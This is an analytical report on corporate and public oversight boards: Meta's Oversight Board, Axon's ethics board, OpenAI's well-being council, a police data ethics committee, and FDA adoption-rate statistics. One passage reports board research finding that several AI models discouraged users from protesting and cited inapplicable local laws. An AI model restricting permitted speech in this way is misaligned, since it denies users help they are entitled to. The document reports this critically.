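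In the Biden case, Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024 and planned to stop removing content under the old rule in July. From then on, staff were to leave up an AI video of a politician saying something she had never said unless it broke another rule, such as the one against interfering with voting. Photographers soon complained that Meta was labelling their genuine pictures. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and later made the label less prominent on content that people had only edited with AI, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Make Labels For Content Edited, Modified By AI Tools Less Prominent*.

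Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that users saw more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram over 29 days in October 2024. The labels appeared on screens more than 380 billion times on Facebook alone, but users clicked on them or took some other action only about 26 million times, or roughly once in 15,000 appearances. People can read a label without clicking on it, so these figures don't show whether users ignored the labels or whether the labels stopped anyone from being misled.

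"In full" also overstated what Meta had done in other ways. Meta's figures covered October, although the board had asked for the first 90 days after a launch in May. Meta may have given the board the missing data privately. More importantly, the Biden video would probably still have no label today. It was a simple loop made without AI, and Meta attaches the ordinary label when it detects signs of AI or users disclose using it. Meta's more prominent "high risk" label can cover such videos, but only if they are particularly likely to deceive the public about something important.

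The board had also asked for labels on all identical copies. In 2025, in a case about manipulated audio, it repeated this recommendation for the "high risk" label, and this time Meta promised to carry it out only in part. In September 2026 the board called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

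The board was only one reason for the change. Meta had begun reviewing its policy in spring 2023, consulted more than 120 outside groups and experts, and surveyed 23,000 people, 82 percent of whom wanted warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they did not say. Meta was already labelling posts that its fact-checkers had rated as altered, as well as realistic images from its own AI tool, so Yoshino overstates the case in saying that Meta "shockingly" was not labelling manipulated media until the board pointed it out. The board's influence is clearer in the decision to stop removing videos, for which Meta expressly cited its recommendation.

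### Five possible answers

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* sets out the five answers the company can give. The examples are all from April and May 2026.

| Meta's answer | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing in full | Meta agrees and has done it or will do it | Check the data used to train software that detects hateful emojis |
| Implementing in part | Meta agrees with the overall aim and will do related work | Invest in better tools for detecting AI-made content |
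| Assessing feasibility | Meta is still studying it | Publish the penalties for users who don't disclose AI content |
| Work Meta already does | Meta considers that existing work covers it | Find dangerous misinformation in a crisis without relying on outside partners |
| No further action | Meta refuses, because it disagrees or thinks it can't be done | Write a separate set of rules for AI-made content |

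All the examples except the emoji one come from a single case, about a fabricated video of an attack on Israel during its 2025 conflict with Iran. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), which the Oversight Board published on 10 March, called for stronger detection tools, better labels and clear information about where a video came from. Meta was quick to disable three accounts linked to the page that had posted the video, a step reported in Tech Edition's *Oversight Board urges Meta to introduce new rules for AI-generated content*.

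The seven recommendations fared worse than those in the Biden case. Meta replied on 8 May that it would implement three in part and study two more. It refused one and said it already did the other. Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the board, called the refusal to write separate rules "a missed opportunity" (Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*). He also worried about the two under study, because Meta had been studying a few earlier recommendations for more than two years. One of the two would make "high risk" labels much more common by giving automated systems and ordinary reviewers a clearer way to refer posts upwards. Until Meta does something like that, a good rule about these labels may reach only a few specialists.

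Meta also gives each recommendation a status, and "complete" can mean that it has finished only the part it agreed to do. When Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers follow what spread on its platforms, the board asked it to give former users access to the new tool within three weeks of applying, and to prove this with a list of those users and their waiting times. Meta opened a new application portal, declined to share the list for privacy reasons and marked the recommendation as partly implemented and complete. The example comes from Meta's published appendix on its progress in the second half of 2025. Of its 89 entries, 21 were complete, 49 were in progress and 17 were "long term", and Meta planned no further updates on the other two.

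According to the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, a committee of board members checks Meta's progress on the recommendations for itself, using public data and some of Meta's internal data, and publishes the results in a tracker.

The emoji recommendation is a sign of how the job is changing. Yoshino describes an older case in which Meta left up a post encouraging transgender people to kill themselves, because its meaning depended on a picture and caption together. The board asked whether moderators had enough training to recognise such posts. But Meta now plans to use more advanced AI models for moderation. If software makes the first decision, the advice needs to reach the engineers who choose its training data and instructions. In Aswad, Carozza and colleagues' *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the co-chairs welcome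 the plan but want regular audits of the models' performance, with public results.

### How much the board has done

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the board's count, Meta had adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that, by Meta's own count, the company had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

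Meta's percentages are not comparable with the board's. At the end of 2024, Meta reported that it was implementing, or assessing whether it could implement, 80 percent of the 292 recommendations the board had made by then. That figure includes recommendations Meta might still reject, and neither side's percentage shows what Meta would have done without the board.

Yoshino says that Meta has always obeyed the binding rulings, including one against Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. The board ordered Meta to take down a speech that it believed incited violence against his opponents, though its members feared he would ban Facebook in response. Before joining the board, Yoshino kept asking whether its decisions would be binding. He now thinks its recommendations have mattered more, because many of the rulings only corrected mistakes that Meta would have admitted anyway.

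### What the board could not stop

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the company's use of outside fact-checkers in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports that he did not consult the board and that the changes surprised it. Meta's contract covers rulings on posts and did not require him to ask. The changes also affected old recommendations. In its answer on the Biden case, Meta had relied partly on nearly 100 fact-checking organisations continuing to review false AI content.

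Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and others asked the members to resign in protest. The board stayed and asked Meta to study the new rules' effects on LGBT people and on people in poorer regions, and to remove the word "transgenderism" from the hate-speech policy. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing feasibility. Its table still had the same answer a year later, which is longer than Meta should need to assess deleting one word.

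Meta consulted the board before taking Community Notes, its replacement for fact-checking, abroad. Community Notes lets users add context to one another's posts. In November 2025 the board agreed to advise on which countries Meta should leave out, and in June 2026 Meta promised to follow part of the advice. The board could therefore influence how Community Notes spread, but it had no say in whether Meta dropped fact-checking.

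The board also decides very few cases. In 2024 it issued 53 decisions and one advisory opinion, while it receives millions of requests. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* notes that decisions can take months, although the board has a faster procedure. Kate Klonick, a law professor who observed from inside Meta as it set up the board, considers this criticism misguided. She argues that many appeals concern plain errors and that the recommendations do more good than another thousand rulings would. The recommendations probably do more to improve Meta's policies, but they do little for a user whose appeal the board never reviews.

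The board is also expensive. The $280 million that Meta committed in 2019 and 2022 works out to $1.4 million for each of 200 decisions. This figure is rough, because the money also pays for recommendations and research, and the total excludes the later top-up. Most AI companies would need something smaller.

Observers disagree about whether the board has been worthwhile. Newton writes in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that "few are satisfied with the result". Klonick found the opposite among people who deal with the board, including senior Meta staff who had once tried to kill it. She suggests one reason is that the board does a lot of hard thinking that the policy team would otherwise have to do.

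### The search for a second client

The board would like to work for other companies, including AI developers. According to AInauten's summary of the Engadget report, some have privately signalled that they are open to the idea, but Meta has so far declined to allow it. A second client would make the board less dependent on Meta's money, which has been shrinking.

Earlier approaches to other technology companies failed. According to Yoshino, the companies saw the board as beholden to Meta, worried about confidentiality, did not want a competitor to get the credit, and could read the board's opinions for free. Klonick heard a simpler explanation from companies that had considered boards of their own: their reputations were not in as much trouble as Meta's.

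In July 2026 the board published research on AI models on its own initiative. It asked ten models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others, for material such as protest materials and satire about particular governments. The models were more likely to advise users against protesting when the government restricted speech. Some cited local laws as the reason, although the researchers were in Australia, where those laws do not apply. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the companies have no obligation to respond. Meta would have answered the same findings in writing within 60 days if they had come through its usual process for board recommendations.

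### What the members propose for AI companies

Yoshino and his fellow member Ronaldo Lemos want frontier AI companies to set up independent bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. Their minimum requirements are:

- funding that the company cannot take back
- members from around the world, with fixed, staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause
- a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act
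- published decisions with reasons
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both

They also want the body to apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. They think Anthropic's trust is not nearly open enough.

Most of the list follows from the board's own experience. The January 2025 changes are a reason to add a duty to consult the board before changing any rule that the company rewrote on the board's advice. Yoshino says that if the board were starting today, several companies should fund it from the beginning, because rivals won't join once one company has made it its own. He would still want more than one such body, so that none became too powerful.

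Suzanne Nossel, another member, is more concerned with users. Anthropic has published a "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should behave. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel objects that it gives users no rights. She wants them to get explanations of decisions that affect them and a way to contest harmful answers and unexplained refusals. An independent body could then review such complaints in public. She concedes that the Oversight Board's powers are "sharply limited".

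Nossel returned to the subject in September with *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), which draws on her time on the board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. An irrevocable trust binds a company in a similar way, though Meta's commitment lasts only until 2028. On 1 October, two days after the White House accord, the board published an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

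These people have unusual experience, but they are recommending something like their own employer while it is looking for clients. That doesn't make them wrong, but an AI company should also ask whether the board's methods suit its own problems.

### Judging a post and judging a model

Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Yoshino with Klonick, doubts that Yoshino's principles apply to AI oversight. It is fairly easy to decide that a call to kill a group of people must be removed, but few people have the knowledge or the time to decide whether a company should build an AI agent that could replace 10,000 workers. Klonick adds that the Oversight Board protects users' right to speak, while a body like Anthropic's trust is supposed to protect humanity's safety. Yoshino replies that his principles are about how to organise oversight, so they apply to both. He also prefers human rights law to the ethical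 views of a small group of philosophers inside a company.

Frazier and Klonick have the stronger argument about binding decisions. Anyone can watch a seven-second video, but to rule on the hacking model in the invented case, members would need to understand the results from 50 simulated hospitals. They would have 14 days, whereas the Biden decision took about four months after the board accepted the case. Mistakes about posts are also easier to reverse than the release of a downloadable model. Human rights law can help members decide whether Claude was right to refuse a political question, but it doesn't specify how many successful break-ins are acceptable.

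The way the board makes recommendations would be easier to copy. A board at the invented company could write:

> The company should repeat the hospital test each time it retrains a released model. The board will consider this recommendation implemented when the company has published the results of three consecutive tests, each within ten days of the retraining.

The company would have 60 days to accept or refuse the recommendation. If it accepted, the head of testing would know what to schedule, and the board could check the dates without access to the model.

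## How to tell that a board is being bypassed

A company can usually bypass its advisers without refusing their advice, by announcing a plan before asking about it, asking about a smaller plan than the one it has in mind, or no longer calling meetings. This is fairly easy to spot at Meta, which publishes its replies to its board. Most boards leave no such record, so outsiders have to rely on dates, membership lists and the occasional resignation letter. Axon and OpenAI both set up boards to advise the people building their products, and both chief executives then announced something important without first consulting those boards. At West Midlands Police, by contrast, analysts took their projects to a committee before officers used them.

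### Axon's board and the body cameras

Axon sells Tasers, police body cameras and their software. In 2019 its ethics board advised the company not to put face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough. The chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes him as saying that face matching "raises serious ethical concerns" and also had technical limits on this kind of camera. Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members* reports that Axon promised in June 2019 to follow the advice.

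Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists other results. Axon withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media and promoted legislation to control number-plate readers. It also set up a coalition of community leaders after the board insisted that Axon's ultimate customers should be communities rather than the police. The social media tool is probably the best evidence of the board's influence, since Axon gave up work it had already begun. Face recognition was easier to give up because Smith himself doubted at the time that it worked.

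### Eight votes to four, then a surprise

By the spring of 2022, Axon's ethics board had spent more than a year on the company's idea for a drone that carries a Taser, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon proposed a limited pilot in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. According to Government Fleet, members worried that police would misuse the drone, that it would increase the use of force, and that the harm would fall mostly on communities the police already watched too closely. They voted eight to four against the pilot. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also told the company which controls a responsible pilot would need, and they had started writing a public report.

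On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools. He compared them to sprinklers, which sit in a building until there is a fire. He wrote on Twitter that it was time "to make this technology a reality" and to begin a public discussion of the ethics (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*).

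Axon's board had never studied this use of drones. Its vote concerned an officer who had already drawn a gun, whereas the new plan called for putting drones in place beforehand and surrounding schools with live-streaming cameras. Members had for years warned Axon against constant live surveillance. Before the announcement, they pleaded with the company to hold back, so they evidently had some warning, though their statement says none of them had expected it.

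Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June. Schuett and colleagues say the board had eleven members, but twelve had voted in May, and Al-Sibai also gives twelve in *Most of Company's Ethics Board Resigns in Disgust Over Taser-Wielding Drones*. The nine wrote that they had accepted from the start that they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They left because Axon had broken its commitment to consult them, and because the plan for Taser-equipped drones convinced them that the company had not taken in the values they had spent years arguing for.

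### The company's side

Axon halted the project. Smith called the resignations "unfortunate" and said the members had left before he could hear or address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He said he respected their choice and would keep looking for people to challenge the company's thinking. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, replied that what Smith called a public dialogue "was really just jumping over the head of the board".

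Smith is partly right. He announced an idea rather than a finished product, and it is better for people to argue about armed drones in schools before anyone builds them. But he could have consulted the board as well as the public. The members already knew the drone well, and an emergency meeting about schools might have taken a week. His complaint that they left too early would be stronger if he had brought the school plan to them before announcing it on Twitter.

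The halt was also less final than it looked. The digital-rights group EFF (2022), which disclosed that one of its staff had sat on the board, described the plan as thwarted "for now". The Markup reports that Axon later bought a company that makes military drones.

### A new council and an old question

In September 2022 Axon announced a successor, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Regina Holloway, the Axon vice president responsible for community relations, said in a press release (TMCnet, 2022) that the council's community leaders and academics would help the company "develop fresh ideas" about justice and equity.

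Axon has described its council's reach in two different ways. In its 2024 account of the council, Axon describes members who work to ensure that ethics and equity are part of "all Axon products and services". Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says the council gives its views on a limited number of early-stage products a year. The narrower description is more credible, because a company has no reason to understate its own council's reach. It leaves open who picks the products. If Axon does, it can keep a controversial product away from the council without breaking any promise.

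Face recognition came back in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial with Axon's body cameras. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) calls the trial limited. The cameras check anyone within about four feet of the officer against a watchlist of 6,341 people. The officer gets no alert during the test, and the police and Axon say that they delete images without a match.

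Smith told the Associated Press that this was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, in a story carried by the Daily Herald. Friedman, by then a former chair, said nobody should use technology with such risks "unless there's some clear indication of the benefits", and worried that Axon was moving ahead without enough debate, testing or expert vetting. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that Alberta's privacy commissioner had not approved the trial either. It also quotes legal scholar Gideon Christian, who objected that police would now watch the public with cameras meant to watch the police on the public's behalf.

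Axon may not have broken its word. EFF points out that the company had only said it would pause, and that it kept researching face recognition in the meantime. The 2019 objection was partly about reliability, and software can improve a good deal in six years, so advice to wait should lapse at some point. But the board apparently never specified how reliable the software had to become, and by 2025 most of the people who could have judged whether it was good enough had resigned. A recommendation with a test for completion, like the ones Meta's board writes, would still have been usable after they left. For example, the board could have asked for a published error rate for each ethnic group, measured by an independent laboratory, before any street trial.

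### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The eight original members, listed in Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, came from psychology, psychiatry, public health and the study of how people use computers. Several specialised in children and teenagers. None was an expert in suicide prevention, as *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reported. OpenAI also consults a separate network of doctors, but the omission is odd because by March 2026 the company faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths.

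OpenAI was frank about the authority of its well-being council. The announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), says, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", and an earlier post, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, says much the same. Members were to have regular check-ins and recurring meetings with the company, but the announcement gives them no right to an answer or to publish.

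While OpenAI was building parental controls, it asked individual members of its advisory board which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their comments shaped the tone of those messages.

A few hours after the council's debut, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. He had not told his employees beforehand, so the council probably had no chance to advise on it. Its members had met OpenAI's teams in person only the week before.

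OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, three months after the announcement. All the members reportedly opposed it. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming a close bond with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them it intended to proceed despite their concerns. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also reports that work continued after the warning.

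The worry about minors was well founded. At one point, OpenAI's age-prediction software misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. OpenAI had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have let in about 12 million of them.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date, but insisted that the feature was still coming. On 26 March it confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that there was still no date in September.

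The council got the result it wanted, but many others opposed the plan too. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes engineers who could not get the models to write erotica without also producing illegal scenarios, and employees who asked what erotica had to do with benefiting humanity. Some investors thought the "relatively small upside" did not justify the risk to the company's reputation. According to The Next Web, the investors may have been decisive.

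OpenAI gave one hint that the advisers mattered. It said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything, and attachment was the council's first objection. But a company that has lost interest in a product for commercial reasons would also prefer to talk about research. OpenAI made the statement two months after the council objected, and had carried on in the meantime.

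The council has shrunk. OpenAI's page announcing it now lists six members, without Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, and gives no reason for the change. In August, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted a Dr Sara Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. If she is the same person, as seems likely, one of the council's outside critics now works for the company, which may be good for the product but leaves one fewer outsider to object to it.

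### Review before use in the West Midlands

In 2019 West Midlands Police and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up an independent data ethics committee. The force's analysts brought it their projects before officers used them. The committee could advise the force to go ahead, go ahead with changes, come back with more information or stop. It had no veto, so its formal powers were hardly stronger than those of Axon's board, but unlike that board it published its papers and minutes.

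One of the projects was Most Serious Violence, a tool the force was developing with Home Office money to predict who would commit a first offence with a gun or knife within the next two years. In 2020 Wired reported, from the committee's published papers, that the developers had found an error in the tool's training data. The tool was far less accurate than they had believed, and they stopped work on it in that form before any officer had relied on it.

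The developers, not the committee, found the error. But they had to explain it to the committee, which published what it received, so a journalist could read about the failure without a leak. At OpenAI, the public learned of the council's January objection only because somebody talked to a newspaper.

### Six signs and the traces they leave

| Sign | What outsiders can check | What members can do |
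|---|---|---|
| Consultation after the announcement | The announcement is older than the board's first paper or meeting on the subject | Publish both dates and ask for a pause until the board has given its opinion |
| A question narrowed beforehand | The product does more, or reaches more people, than the plan in the board's opinion | Write into the opinion which uses it covers, and that it covers no others |
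| Missing documents | The opinion relies on summaries, or lists requests that nobody met | List what members asked for and did not receive |
| Unanswered advice | The deadline for a reply has passed, or the advice stays "under study" for a year | Publish a dated list of open advice and take it to the directors or the minister |
| Lapsed meetings | The gap between meetings is longer than the charter allows | Call a meeting, or publish the gap if only the organisation can call one |
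| Unfilled seats | The list of members gets shorter without a notice | Propose candidates and put the number of vacancies in every opinion |

Every sign can have an innocent cause. A board may skip a meeting because there is nothing to discuss, a member may leave for a better job, and a company may withhold documents because they contain other people's secrets. A company may also have to act before it can consult anyone, for instance to close a security hole that attackers are already using. A charter can let the company act first in an emergency and tell the board within 24 hours, but a decision to sell armed drones to schools would not qualify.

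A narrowed question is the hardest kind of bypass to see from outside, because the company can truthfully say that the board gave an opinion. Suppose the invented company asks its board whether 200 hospitals may use the hacking model to test their own networks. The members see sensible safeguards and agree. A week later the company offers the same model to anyone who pays, and mentions that its external board has reviewed it. The members have no good reply if they wrote only "the board supports release". If they wrote "the board supports release to the 200 hospitals on the attached list, and has not considered any other customer", a journalist can quickly see that the board did not consider the wider release.

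Board members often ask for documents such as test results in conversation, get a vague promise and forget about it by the next meeting. They should ask in writing, with a date, and have the secretary keep a list of requests. After three months, the list will show whether they are dealing with a slow colleague or a company that doesn't want them to know.

### Before anyone resigns

Members have most of their bargaining power before they join, when the company wants their names and has not yet announced them. That is the time to ask for the right to publish an opinion and for a promise that the company will consult them before announcements. Axon's members had both to some degree, and although the company did not keep the promise, they had a specific commitment to cite. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither a right to publish nor a promise of consultation.

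Once on the board, members can raise the pressure gradually. In the 200-hospital case, the chair might write to the chief executive on launch day and ask her to correct the claim that the board had reviewed the launch. If she refuses, the members can publish a second opinion on the wider release. They can ask to speak to the company's directors, who may not know the plan changed. They can also forbid the company to use their names to promote the product, which requires no sacrifice from them and makes the product harder to publicize.

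Members can criticise a company in public and keep their seats. Axon's advisers attacked the school plan almost as soon as Smith announced it, days before they resigned. Members without a right to publish are in a harder position, because leaking a warning may stop a bad product, but the company will then tell the whole board less, including the members who kept quiet. The leak about adult mode helped OpenAI's users, but it would still have been better for everyone if the council could have published its objection on its own web page.

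### What resignation costs

Axon's board members each gave up about $15,000 a year, if they attended both meetings, but the larger loss was access. Their statement describes "an unparalleled view" of what makers of police technology were producing and, more importantly, of what they were thinking of producing next. The members had used what they learned to warn legislators, police forces and the public. Friedman could still criticise the body-camera test when it began in 2025, but as a law professor talking to a reporter.

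The resignations also left only three members, too few to be much of a board. Those who had resigned then had no say in the successor Axon designed, whose brief covered only some of its products.

But the resignations drew attention to the drones at a bad time for Axon. How much they contributed to the halt is uncertain. Al-Sibai reports that the company was already pulling the school plan when the nine left, and EFF thanked both the board and the people who had protested on social media. Smith may have backed down because of the public reaction, because he knew the resignations were coming, or both.

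Members of Meta's board faced a similar choice in January 2025 and stayed, and some later advice on Community Notes got through to the company. They had more reason to stay than members of a board that can only advise, because their rulings on posts still bound the company. Nine people who leave together and publish a statement setting out the vote and the dates also tell the public far more than one member who leaves quietly. Przybylski's name has disappeared from OpenAI's page without explanation, and nobody outside can tell whether he objected to something or was busy.

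Members would benefit from agreeing in advance on what would make them resign, since it is hard to think clearly in the four days after an announcement. For example, they might agree that if the company announces a product in their field without consulting them, they will give it 14 days to pause and resign together if it doesn't. The company should know about the agreement, because the aim is to avoid having to resign.

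### Do these boards just lend companies a good name?

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company displays ethical principles or advisers mainly for publicity. They say such a company benefits from its advisory board members' reputations and gives them a title in return, but doesn't change its products.

OpenAI's use of its council gives some support to the critics. In February 2026, a month after the members had reportedly opposed adult mode, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentioned working closely with experts from the council and also discussed lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health. In May, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) included a warm quotation from council member Munmun De Choudhury. Neither post mentions the council's objection to adult mode, so anyone who relied on OpenAI's own announcements would conclude that the council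 approved of everything.

But the features in those posts are real. Trusted Contact lets an adult user name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. A trained person reviews every alert before it goes out. De Choudhury presumably praised it because she thinks it will help people. OpenAI has also never claimed that the council can stop anything, and has publicly denied giving it that power, so it can hardly be deceiving people about it.

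Axon's board members had an even better answer, at least until 2022. They could point to a product the company had dropped and to public reports it may not have wanted. They also thought that the company's rivals and customers, as well as legislators, learned from their work whether or not Axon took their advice. Board members can also withdraw the credibility they give a company. The nine resignations hurt Axon's reputation more than never having had a board would have.

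The critics are arguably right about boards that can't publish, because the public hears about such a board's approval but not its objections. They are wrong about boards in general. The kind of advice the company takes also matters. The successes that OpenAI attributes to its council are all additions to ChatGPT, such as parental controls and alerts. Adult mode is the one known case in which the members asked the company to give up something that Altman expected to bring growth and revenue, and the company told them beforehand that it would carry on.

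A contract can make it harder to borrow the members' reputations without their consent:

> The company will give the board a full description of any new product in the board's field at least ten working days before announcing it. Whenever the company mentions the board in connection with a product, it will link to the board's opinion on that product or state that the board has not given one. The company will publish the date of every board meeting and the current list of members, and announce each departure within ten working days. A departing member may add a statement of up to 300 words, which the company may cut only to protect trade secrets or personal data.

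Under these terms, OpenAI could still have quoted De Choudhury on Trusted Contact, with a link to the council's opinion of it. Altman could not have announced adult mode on the day the council debuted. Smith would have had to show his advisers the school plan and wait two weeks, and he might have reconsidered it in that time.

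## Measuring whether a board changes decisions

A board has influence if its advice leads an organisation to do something it would not otherwise have done. Influence is hard to measure because nobody can know what the organisation would have done without the board. Similarly, nobody can know what Rick Smith would have done if he had waited two weeks and listened to his advisers. The adoption rates that the American reactor committee and Meta's board report don't resolve this difficulty, because they show only how often the organisation did what its advisers recommended.

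A company's decisions can match most of a board's recommendations even if the board has no influence. For example, if the head of testing at the invented company has already booked a second hospital test when the board recommends one, the decision will match the recommendation, but the advice won't have changed it. Board members who want a good record can also recommend only what they expect the company to accept.

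### One board, five adoption rates

Suppose a board makes 100 recommendations over three years and the company counts 75 of them as adopted. An evaluator checks the files and finds that staff were already working on 20 of the 75 before the board recommended them, and that the company carried out another 25 only in part. The remaining 30 were new to the staff, and the company carried them out in full.

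| What the evaluator credits to the board | Calculation | Share of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the company counts as adopted | 75 | 75% |
| Only steps that staff had not already begun | 75 − 20 | 55% |
| Only steps that the company carried out in full | 75 − 25 | 50% |
| New steps, with half credit for partial ones | 30 + 12.5 | 42.5% |
| Only new steps that the company carried out in full | 75 − 20 − 25 | 30% |

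The 30 percent is the closest measure of the board's influence, but it could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the board may have saved some of the 20 existing projects from a budget cut, and because a partial adoption that keeps a dangerous model off the market for a month matters more than a full adoption that corrects a web page. It could be too high if staff would have thought of some of the 30 steps themselves a few weeks later, or if a regulator was about to demand them.

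The evaluator needs the list of recommendations as well as the totals. If all 20 projects already under way were among the 25 partial adoptions, the strictest count would be 50 rather than 30.

Judging a board by its adoption rate also discourages ambitious recommendations. Suppose a company adopted 75 of a board's 100 recommendations, and the board held back 50 harder ones, five of which the company would have accepted. If the board had made all 150, the company would have done five more useful things, but the adoption rate would have fallen from 75 to 53 percent. If the board's funding depends on that rate, its members will probably keep such ideas to themselves.

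### How the American drug regulator treats its advisers' votes

The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices, have a much longer record than any AI board. These committees of outside experts vote in public on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency is free to ignore their votes. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with what the agency then did. RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* lists 271 of the meetings as being about new products, 78 about new uses for existing products and 27 about safety measures.

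The agency departed from the advice in 22 percent of cases, or about 83 meetings. It was stricter than its advisers in three quarters of those, for example by refusing a product they had supported, and more lenient in the rest.

The agency departed from the committee's advice more often when the committee was divided. This pattern fits the idea that a clear vote persuades the agency, but it would also appear if the votes had no effect. When a trial shows plainly that a drug works, the advisers and the agency's own reviewers will reach the same answer separately, and when the results are unclear, each group is more likely to be divided.

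Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked only at drugs, from 2010 to 2021. The agency's actions agreed with 262 of 298 votes, or 88 percent. For new drugs, they measured agreement twice, and the second measurement reversed the direction of the typical departure:

| When they checked | Agreement | Not approved after a vote in favour | Approved after a vote against |
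|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 185 of 215 (86%) | 22 | 8 |
| 30 November 2022 | 182 of 207 (88%) | 5 | 20 |

The second row excludes eight votes because the advisers later voted again on the same drugs. After one year, the agency looks stricter than its advisers. Zhang and colleagues, who also followed cases for only a year, found the same. With a longer follow-up, the agency looks more lenient because it went on approving both drugs the advisers had supported and drugs they had opposed, though the agreement rate hardly changed.

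Some of those late approvals were not really disagreements. One committee voted to defer a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until a trial had finished, and the agency waited for the results before approving it. Comparing only the vote with the final outcome would count this as the agency overruling its advisers, even though it did what they asked. With two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, the committees also wanted to wait, but the agency approved the drugs before the trial results arrived.

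Smaller choices about how to count votes also affect the results. Daval and colleagues left out tied votes, while *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counted them as disagreements. A yes or no vote may also hide what members thought. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* searched nearly 15 years of transcripts for members who struggled to choose between the two. An agency that follows a reluctant yes but ignores the doubts behind it is still counted as having taken the advice.

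Daval and colleagues interpret the 88 percent figure cautiously. The advisers may have persuaded the agency, or they may have correctly predicted what it would do anyway. The agency may also have organised the meeting to get the answer it wanted. A better study would compare the staff's view before each meeting with the decision afterwards, and concentrate on cases where the committee disagreed with the staff. This should be feasible, since the agency's reviewers present their own analysis to the committee.

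### Advisers whom the agency stops asking

An agreement rate covers only the questions that the organisation chose to ask. The FDA consulted a committee on 55 percent of the new drugs it approved in 2010 and on 6 percent in 2021, according to a study cited in Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*. The agreement rate was fairly steady over the period, so it would not have shown that committees could influence far fewer approvals.

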